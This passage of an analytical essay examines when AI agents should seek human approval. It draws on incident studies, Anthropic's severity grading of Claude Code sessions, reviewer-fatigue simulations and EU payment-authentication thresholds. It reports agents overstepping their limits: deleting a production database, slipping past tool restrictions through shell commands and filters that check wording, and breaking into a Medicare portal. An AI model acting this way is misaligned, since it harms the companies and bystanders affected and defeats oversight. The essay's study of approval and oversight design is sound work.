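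Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports that show why written instructions aren't enough. In 56 of them, the agent failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 28 of those 56, the model could no longer see the instruction because the software had condensed a long session to save space, so a more obedient model wouldn't solve the problem.

Rules that software enforces can fail too. In 77 reports, a restriction on the agent's built-in tools didn't apply to its shell commands. A product might stop its own file tool from deleting a file but let the agent delete it with a shell command. In 52 reports (some had several causes), a filter checked a command's wording rather than its effect. Such a filter may catch the usual command for deleting files but miss a Python program that does the same thing.

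### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Incident reports can't show how often agents do serious harm, and some are disputed. In October 2026, for example, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 denied reports that an AI agent had deleted the edited footage of a reality series (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*).

The Claude Code sessions that Anthropic graded from May and June 2026 are more systematic evidence. They came only from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. The model that graded them used two scales from 0 to 10. One measured how explicitly the user had asked for an action, and the other measured the severity of the harm:

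| Score | Severity | Anthropic's example |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | Fully reversible and confined to the user's workspace | Overwriting a scratch file |
| **7** | Harm to a live system | Deleting rows from a production database |
| **10** | Irreversible harm to the whole company | Leaking all of its source code |

Anthropic counted unrequested harm as serious if it scored at least 7, which gives the figures of 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

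These percentages don't show how often serious harm occurs in ordinary use, because most sessions may never be flagged. They also may not show which mode is safer overall. Suppose the safety systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions. Out of 100,000 sessions in each mode, they would flag 1,000 manual sessions, including 63 with serious harm, and 3,000 auto-mode sessions, including 72 with serious harm. Auto mode would have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. The real flagging rates could just as easily favour auto mode, but Anthropic didn't publish them. It also didn't publish how many sessions it graded, so we can't tell how much of the gap could be chance.

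Users choose their own mode, which could bias the comparison in either direction. People working on live systems might prefer manual approval because mistakes there do more damage. Their sessions would then contain more serious harm even if both checks worked equally well. Alternatively, people might use auto mode for longer and riskier jobs, which would make the comparison understate auto mode's advantage. Anthropic could settle this by assigning modes at random and grading every session, or a random sample of them.

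A more important limitation for deciding when to ask is that both groups had some protection. The figures compare two ways of checking actions and don't show what happens when every action runs unchecked. Under manual approval, a user may have clicked "yes" to a harmful action they hadn't requested, so some of the 6.3% may reflect careless approvals rather than missing prompts. To measure the harm from never asking, Anthropic would also have to grade sessions in bypass mode.

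The severity scale was made for coding and would work badly for a landlord's agent. Changing an applicant's status to "rejected" is easy to undo and stays within the landlord's database, so a model using this scale might score it near 0. A company whose agents make decisions about people would need to add examples of harm to those people before using a scale like this.

### Who bears the loss

The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that used PocketOS, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some of the newest firms were still being charged for accounts that no longer existed in the restored database.

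The people waiting for their cars had no say in what the agent did, but Crane had strong reason to protect their bookings. The landlord, by contrast, may lose almost nothing by wrongly rejecting an applicant.

The two kinds of loss also differ in how soon someone notices. Crane was in touch with Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of discovering the deletion. People outside the company that runs an agent may not learn of a loss until someone tells them. International Business Times' *An OpenAI Agent Broke Into An Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI took nearly three months to notify the Australian government of a breach in June.

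A mistake that nobody notices can also keep happening. When an agent deletes a production database, the company's work stops and someone investigates. But suppose a letting company's agent matches eviction records by name alone and wrongly rejects two applicants a month. The company may still fill every flat and have no reason to suspect a problem. If the first successful complaint comes after 18 months, the agent will have wrongly rejected 36 people.

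Money can make up for some of these losses better than others. A company can pay staff to rebuild missing records and compensate a customer who had to rent a more expensive car elsewhere. Recovering PocketOS's database didn't give anyone back a missed trip, but a refund and some extra work could put right most of the damage. The applicant is worse off because, once another tenant has moved in, the landlord can correct the eviction record and return any application fee but can't give her the flat. If she had to take somewhere further from work, the extra cost may last for years, and it would be hard to prove how much of it the mistake caused.

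Companies also have less reason to fix mistakes that hurt people who aren't their customers. Replit and Railway each announced changes within days of an angry customer's public posts. Uber's drivers had to go to court, and didn't get the appeal judgment most of them wanted until 2023.

This imbalance affects the evidence too. Of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports, 205 came from GitHub issues, where programmers report software problems. Most of the others came from social media, product forums and blogs. These sources can reveal lost files, but a rejected tenant is unlikely to post on GitHub about an agent she has never heard of. A company that used such reports to estimate the harm from misses would mostly count losses to people who use agents.

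A letting company would have to look for unreported losses itself. It could take 50 past rejections based on eviction records and check the name, date of birth and previous addresses on each record against the application. If three of the records belonged to other people, it would have found three misses, and it could still contact those applicants and correct its files.

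## Where to set the threshold

A letting company that finds three wrong eviction records in a sample of 50 can estimate its error rate at about 6%. To decide whether someone should check every match, it also needs to know how much a wrong rejection costs, how often a check would catch the mistake, and how much each check costs. The same four numbers give a threshold for any type of action.

### The expected-cost rule

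Let p be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, q the chance that a reviewer stops it, and c the cost of asking. If the software doesn't ask, the expected loss is p × L. If it does ask, the company pays c and still suffers the loss whenever the reviewer misses the mistake, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − q) × L. Asking is cheaper when:

p × q × L > c

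Suppose an agent pays suppliers, and one payment in 1,000 is wrong and costs the company $5,000. Without review, the company loses an average of $5 per payment. Asking a person to approve a payment costs $2, for about two minutes of work at $60 an hour. The table shows how much of that $5 a review would save at two values of q. Both values come from Anthropic's August experiment, in which auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands and human testers refused 13.6%.

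| | q = 0.89 | q = 0.136 |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected loss without asking** | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| **Loss prevented by asking** | $4.45 | $0.68 |
| **Cost of asking** | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| **Net benefit** | $2.45 | −$1.32 |

Asking for authorization saves money with the first reviewer but not with the second. A reviewer has to stop 40% of wrong payments to break even, since 40% of $5 is $2. The evidence on people includes rates above and below 40%. On the higher side, participants in Yan's study who reviewed every action refused 60% of the overreaching ones. A company therefore can't tell whether asking saves money without measuring its own reviewers, for example by occasionally inserting a fake bad request. The comparison also understates the case for a classifier, which costs far less than $2 per check.

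L is smaller when the company can reverse a mistake. If it can usually recover $4,000 of a mistaken $5,000 payment, L is $1,000, and even a perfect reviewer would save an average of $1 per prompt, less than the $2 each prompt costs.

The rule leaves out the cost of refusing good actions. In the trial of four kinds of prompt, people refused between 8% and 14% of the safe actions. If reviewers refuse one correct payment in ten, and each refusal costs $30 in late fees and extra work, every prompt costs about $3 more. Asking would then cost $5 in total, which is more than it saves even at q = 0.89.

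Small values of p are hard to measure. A company that checked 1,000 past payments and found no mistakes still couldn't rule out a true rate of three in 1,000. At that rate, a reviewer who caught only 13.6% of mistakes would save $2.04 per prompt, just enough to justify asking.

L is the hardest number to agree on because it depends on whose losses count. Suppose the 6% error rate applies to a landlord's agent, a check costs $5 and catches half the mistakes, and a wrong rejection costs the landlord $50 and the applicant $3,000 in extra rent and travel. Each check saves the landlord $1.50 on average, which is less than the $5 it costs, but it saves about $90 if the applicant's loss is counted too.

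### How each prompt weakens the others

So far q has been a fixed number, but it probably falls as prompts accumulate. In the payment example, the drop from about 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers would reduce the value of a prompt from $0.85 to $0.25.

Each prompt therefore uses up attention that later prompts need, and c doesn't include this effect. A company that applies the rule to one action at a time will miss it.

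Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions a day. Twenty of them have an expected loss of $50 each, and the other 180 have an expected loss of $5 each. The reviewer stops 60% of wrong actions when there are 20 prompts a day but only 10% when there are 200. Each prompt still costs $2.

| | Ask about the riskiest 20 | Ask about all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected loss among actions reviewed** | $1,000 | $1,900 |
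| **Share prevented** | 60% | 10% |
| **Loss prevented** | $600 | $190 |
| **Cost of asking** | $40 | $400 |
| **Net benefit** | $560 | −$210 |

If a manager considered just one of the $5 actions and assumed the reviewer was attentive, they would calculate a $3 benefit from asking. The same calculation would justify asking about all 180 actions, but the extra prompts would tire the reviewer so much that the company would prevent less than a third of the loss it could have prevented by asking about only 20 actions.

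It would be better to estimate how many prompts a reviewer can answer carefully, then use them for the actions where p × q × L is highest. The ranking should include q because some mistakes are much easier to spot than others. A landlord who sees two different dates of birth side by side will probably notice, while a programmer may not be able to tell what a long script does.

### Turan's simulated reviewer

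Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this trade-off for coding agents. He wrote a set of 125 actions and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. He chose hard cases, such as a disguised command to delete files, or a deletion that looks alarming but only removes files a program can download again. A language model, helped by some fixed rules, scored each action's risk from 0 to 100, and the software asked a person about any action whose score reached a threshold.

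Turan assigned a cost to each outcome:

| Correct label | Cost if the action runs | Cost if the software asks |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 0 | 1 |
| **Needs approval** | 5 | 0 |
| **Block** | 50 | 1 |

Under this cost table, asking about almost everything had the lowest average cost because a quarter of Turan's actions belonged in the "block" category. Letting all 125 actions run would cost an average of 14.5 per action, while asking about all of them would cost about 0.6. If only 0.8% belonged in that category, the share of calls that looked irreversible in Anthropic's sample, and the rest were safe, letting everything run would cost 0.4 per action and asking about everything would cost 1. The same cost table can therefore favor asking about everything or about nothing, depending on how common dangerous actions are.

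The table also assumes that a person who is asked always gives the right answer. Turan then replaced this perfect reviewer with a simulated one who gets tired. If C is the number of prompts the reviewer can handle before fatigue begins, the chance of catching a dangerous action after n prompts is:

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first 25 prompts, 70% at the 40th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan tried three values of C and looked for the threshold that let the fewest dangerous actions through, counting both those that ran without a prompt and those the tired reviewer approved.

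| Prompts before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when asking about all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| **25** | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| **50** | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every simulated case, asking reviewers about every action was less safe than asking about roughly two thirds of them. Turan states that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that nobody has fitted the fatigue curve to real people. The simulation shows that the effect is possible and gives a way to calculate it, but it doesn't show how quickly people get worse.

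A company also should not copy the 64% to 72% figure. Turan counted both "needs approval" and "block" actions as dangerous, so 66% of the set is dangerous. A policy that asks about two thirds of the actions therefore asks about roughly as many actions as are dangerous. In ordinary work, where most calls only read or edit something, the safest share would probably be far lower. Turan's reviewer also starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the start.

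### Reviewers who disagree about risk

Turan also tested whether reviewers would agree on the labels. He had language models, rather than people, play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance.

Turan measured the reviewers' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. A kappa of 0 means reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. If two reviewers would agree 40% of the time by chance but agreed 71% of the time, kappa would be (0.71 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.52. Turan found this same value, which researchers usually call moderate agreement.

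The cautious and compliance reviewers agreed fairly well, with a pairwise kappa of 0.71. The pragmatic reviewer agreed much less with either of them, and labelled 87 actions safe, compared with 45 for the cautious one. Turan built in some of this disagreement by giving the models different attitudes to risk. Real colleagues might agree more, or might disagree for reasons that no persona captures.

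Still, the result points to a difficulty with p, because a company has to decide what makes an action wrong before it can count the wrong actions. A company that used the pragmatic reviewer's labels would let nearly twice as many actions run as one that used the cautious reviewer's.

Turan excludes areas such as bank fraud, where the correct answer usually becomes known later and a company can measure who judged better. EU payment law uses this kind of measurement to set its thresholds.

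### Payment limits in the EU

When someone in the EU pays online, their bank or other payment provider normally has to confirm their identity with at least two kinds of evidence, such as a password and a phone. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) also requires the provider to show the payer the amount and recipient, and to use a code that works only for that amount and recipient. The check mainly establishes who is paying, but it therefore also serves as an approval prompt for a single payment.

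Providers can skip the check for an online payment of up to €30 if the payer's earlier payments since the last check either total no more than €100 or number no more than five. For contactless payments in shops, the limits are €50 per payment and either €150 in total or five payments in a row.

The counters limit how much can go wrong before someone has to authenticate again. A provider that uses the €100 counter could let through at most €130, because the earlier payments may total exactly €100 when a final €30 payment arrives. With the five-payment counter, the maximum is €180, from six payments of €30. The choice of counter matters more for very small payments. At €5 each, the €100 counter would let 21 payments through, while the five-payment counter would let only six through.

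For larger amounts, a provider can skip the check if its measured fraud rate is low enough:

| Largest payment without a check | Highest fraud rate for cards | Highest fraud rate for bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
| **€100** | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| **€250** | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| **€500** | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The provider calculates the rate over 90 days by dividing the value of fraudulent remote payments by the value of all remote payments of that type, including those it checked. The fraud total must include money it later recovered. It must also analyse each payment as it happens and apply the check if it finds warning signs such as unusual spending or a known fraud pattern.

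These limits resemble a threshold on p × L, because the law requires a lower chance of fraud as the possible loss rises. If fraud were equally common at every size of payment, the expected loss on the largest exempt card payment would be 13 cents at the €100 limit, 15 cents at €250 and 5 cents at €500.

A provider must tell its regulator as soon as its fraud rate exceeds the limit. If the rate stays too high for two quarters in a row, the provider must stop using the exemption for that range of payments until the rate has been back within the limit for one quarter. Auditors check the figures at least once a year.

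### What the new payment regulation would change

The EU is replacing the law behind these rules. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a compromise text from April, says that the authentication requirements should not change substantially. But it requires the European Banking Authority to draft new exemptions within a year of the regulation's entry into force, based on fraud risk, the amount and recurrence of payments, the payment channel, and whether the payer is a consumer. The €30 limit could therefore stay the same, rise or fall.

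*Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. The European Parliament still had to vote, and Berryman noted on 2 November that "nothing is law yet". In *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, Sartor and Orban (2026) expect that banks will have to comply in the first half of 2028. For now, the existing limits apply.

### Limits for agents that make many small purchases

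The most useful of these ideas for a company's own approval rules is to combine a limit on each purchase with a limit on the running total, which resets whenever someone approves a purchase. With the €30 and €100 limits, an agent making forty €20 purchases would have to ask for approval at every seventh one, five times in all.

The running total should be kept for the whole company, not for each agent or session. The EU rules count spending per payer, so buying from a different shop doesn't reset the counter. If a company ran ten agents, each with its own €100 counter, they could together spend €1,300 before anyone had to approve anything.

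If the agent has already chosen its purchases, the company can do better by asking for approval of all of them at once. The EU rules let a payer approve a batch of payments with one code, tied to the total and the named recipients. For the forty purchases, the payer would see a single prompt showing €800 and the list of suppliers. The approval would not cover payments to other suppliers or spending above that total.

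Payers can also keep a list of trusted recipients. They need to authenticate to change the list, but not to pay someone on it. An agent could have a similar list of suppliers, provided that it can't edit the list itself. This works less well on its own for agents, because an agent could still order 400 chairs instead of four from a trusted supplier, so the company would still need a limit on the total.

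Linking the limit to measured results is attractive because an agent would gain freedom only by making few mistakes and would lose it by making too many. Fraud figures would miss most of these mistakes, since buying the wrong printer with the company's own card isn't fraud. The company would therefore have to count wrong orders itself, perhaps from returns and complaints.

Most companies also buy too little to measure such low rates. If an agent spends €10,000 in a quarter, a limit of 0.13% allows €13 of mistakes, so one mistaken €20 order would breach it. A bank handles enough payments to calculate a reliable rate. A small company would need to accept a higher limit, measure over several years, or rely on results the agent's vendor has pooled from many customers.

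### Harms that people may refuse to price

Money is a natural measure for a shop's purchases, but many people would object to using it to measure the loss of a home. The rule lets the landlord skip a check whenever the saving exceeds the expected loss, even though she gets the saving and the applicant, who never agreed to that exchange, bears the loss.

Including the applicant's loss in L doesn't remove the problem, because dollars can be a poor measure of harm. Suppose two applicants are wrongly rejected. One pays an extra $300 a month in rent elsewhere. The other has less money and settles for a worse flat at no extra cost. The formula would give the second applicant less protection, although she may be worse off.

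It is also hard to set a threshold for rare catastrophes, because nobody can measure a probability as small as one in ten million. Suppose a mistake would cost $10 million and has that chance of happening each time the agent acts. The expected loss is $1 per action, so an authorization prompt that costs $2 would not be worthwhile. If the true chance were one in 100,000, the expected loss would be $100 and the prompt would be worthwhile, but a company might have no way of telling the two cases apart before the disaster.

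The formula can also understate a disaster even when its probability is known. If a company has only $1 million to lose, a manager who counts only the company's losses will treat a $100 million disaster as a $1 million one, although other people would bear the remaining $99 million.

A company that refuses to assign numbers to these harms still has to decide which rejections a person will review. Reviewers have limited time, so sending them every rejection takes their attention from other work, while sending them none in effect treats the applicant's loss as zero. If the company writes its numbers down, other people can at least challenge them.

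A more practical reply is that a company can set fixed rules that override the formula. The rules would prohibit some actions, however small the estimated risk, and always require a person's approval for others. The company would use p × q × L only for actions the rules don't cover.

Anthropic's "hard denies" for auto mode, which cover sending code or secrets to an outside destination, are a working example of the first kind of rule. The classifier still has to recognise the action, but nobody has to estimate the chance of a leak or the value of the secrets each time.

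To prevent catastrophes, prohibiting an action is usually better than requiring approval for it, because a prohibition doesn't depend on q. A ban on deleting backups is a small loss for an agent that has no reason to delete them, but a larger one for an agent whose job is to manage them.

An outright ban on decisions about people would often defeat the purpose of having the agent. A landlord, for example, has to turn down most of her applicants. She could instead adopt a fixed rule of confirming every eviction record herself, even if she calculated that the checks weren't worth her time.

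The landlord could also delete that rule the next day. Fixed rules reliably protect the applicant only if someone other than the landlord can require them. Canada's government does this by requiring a person to make the final decision at its two highest impact levels.
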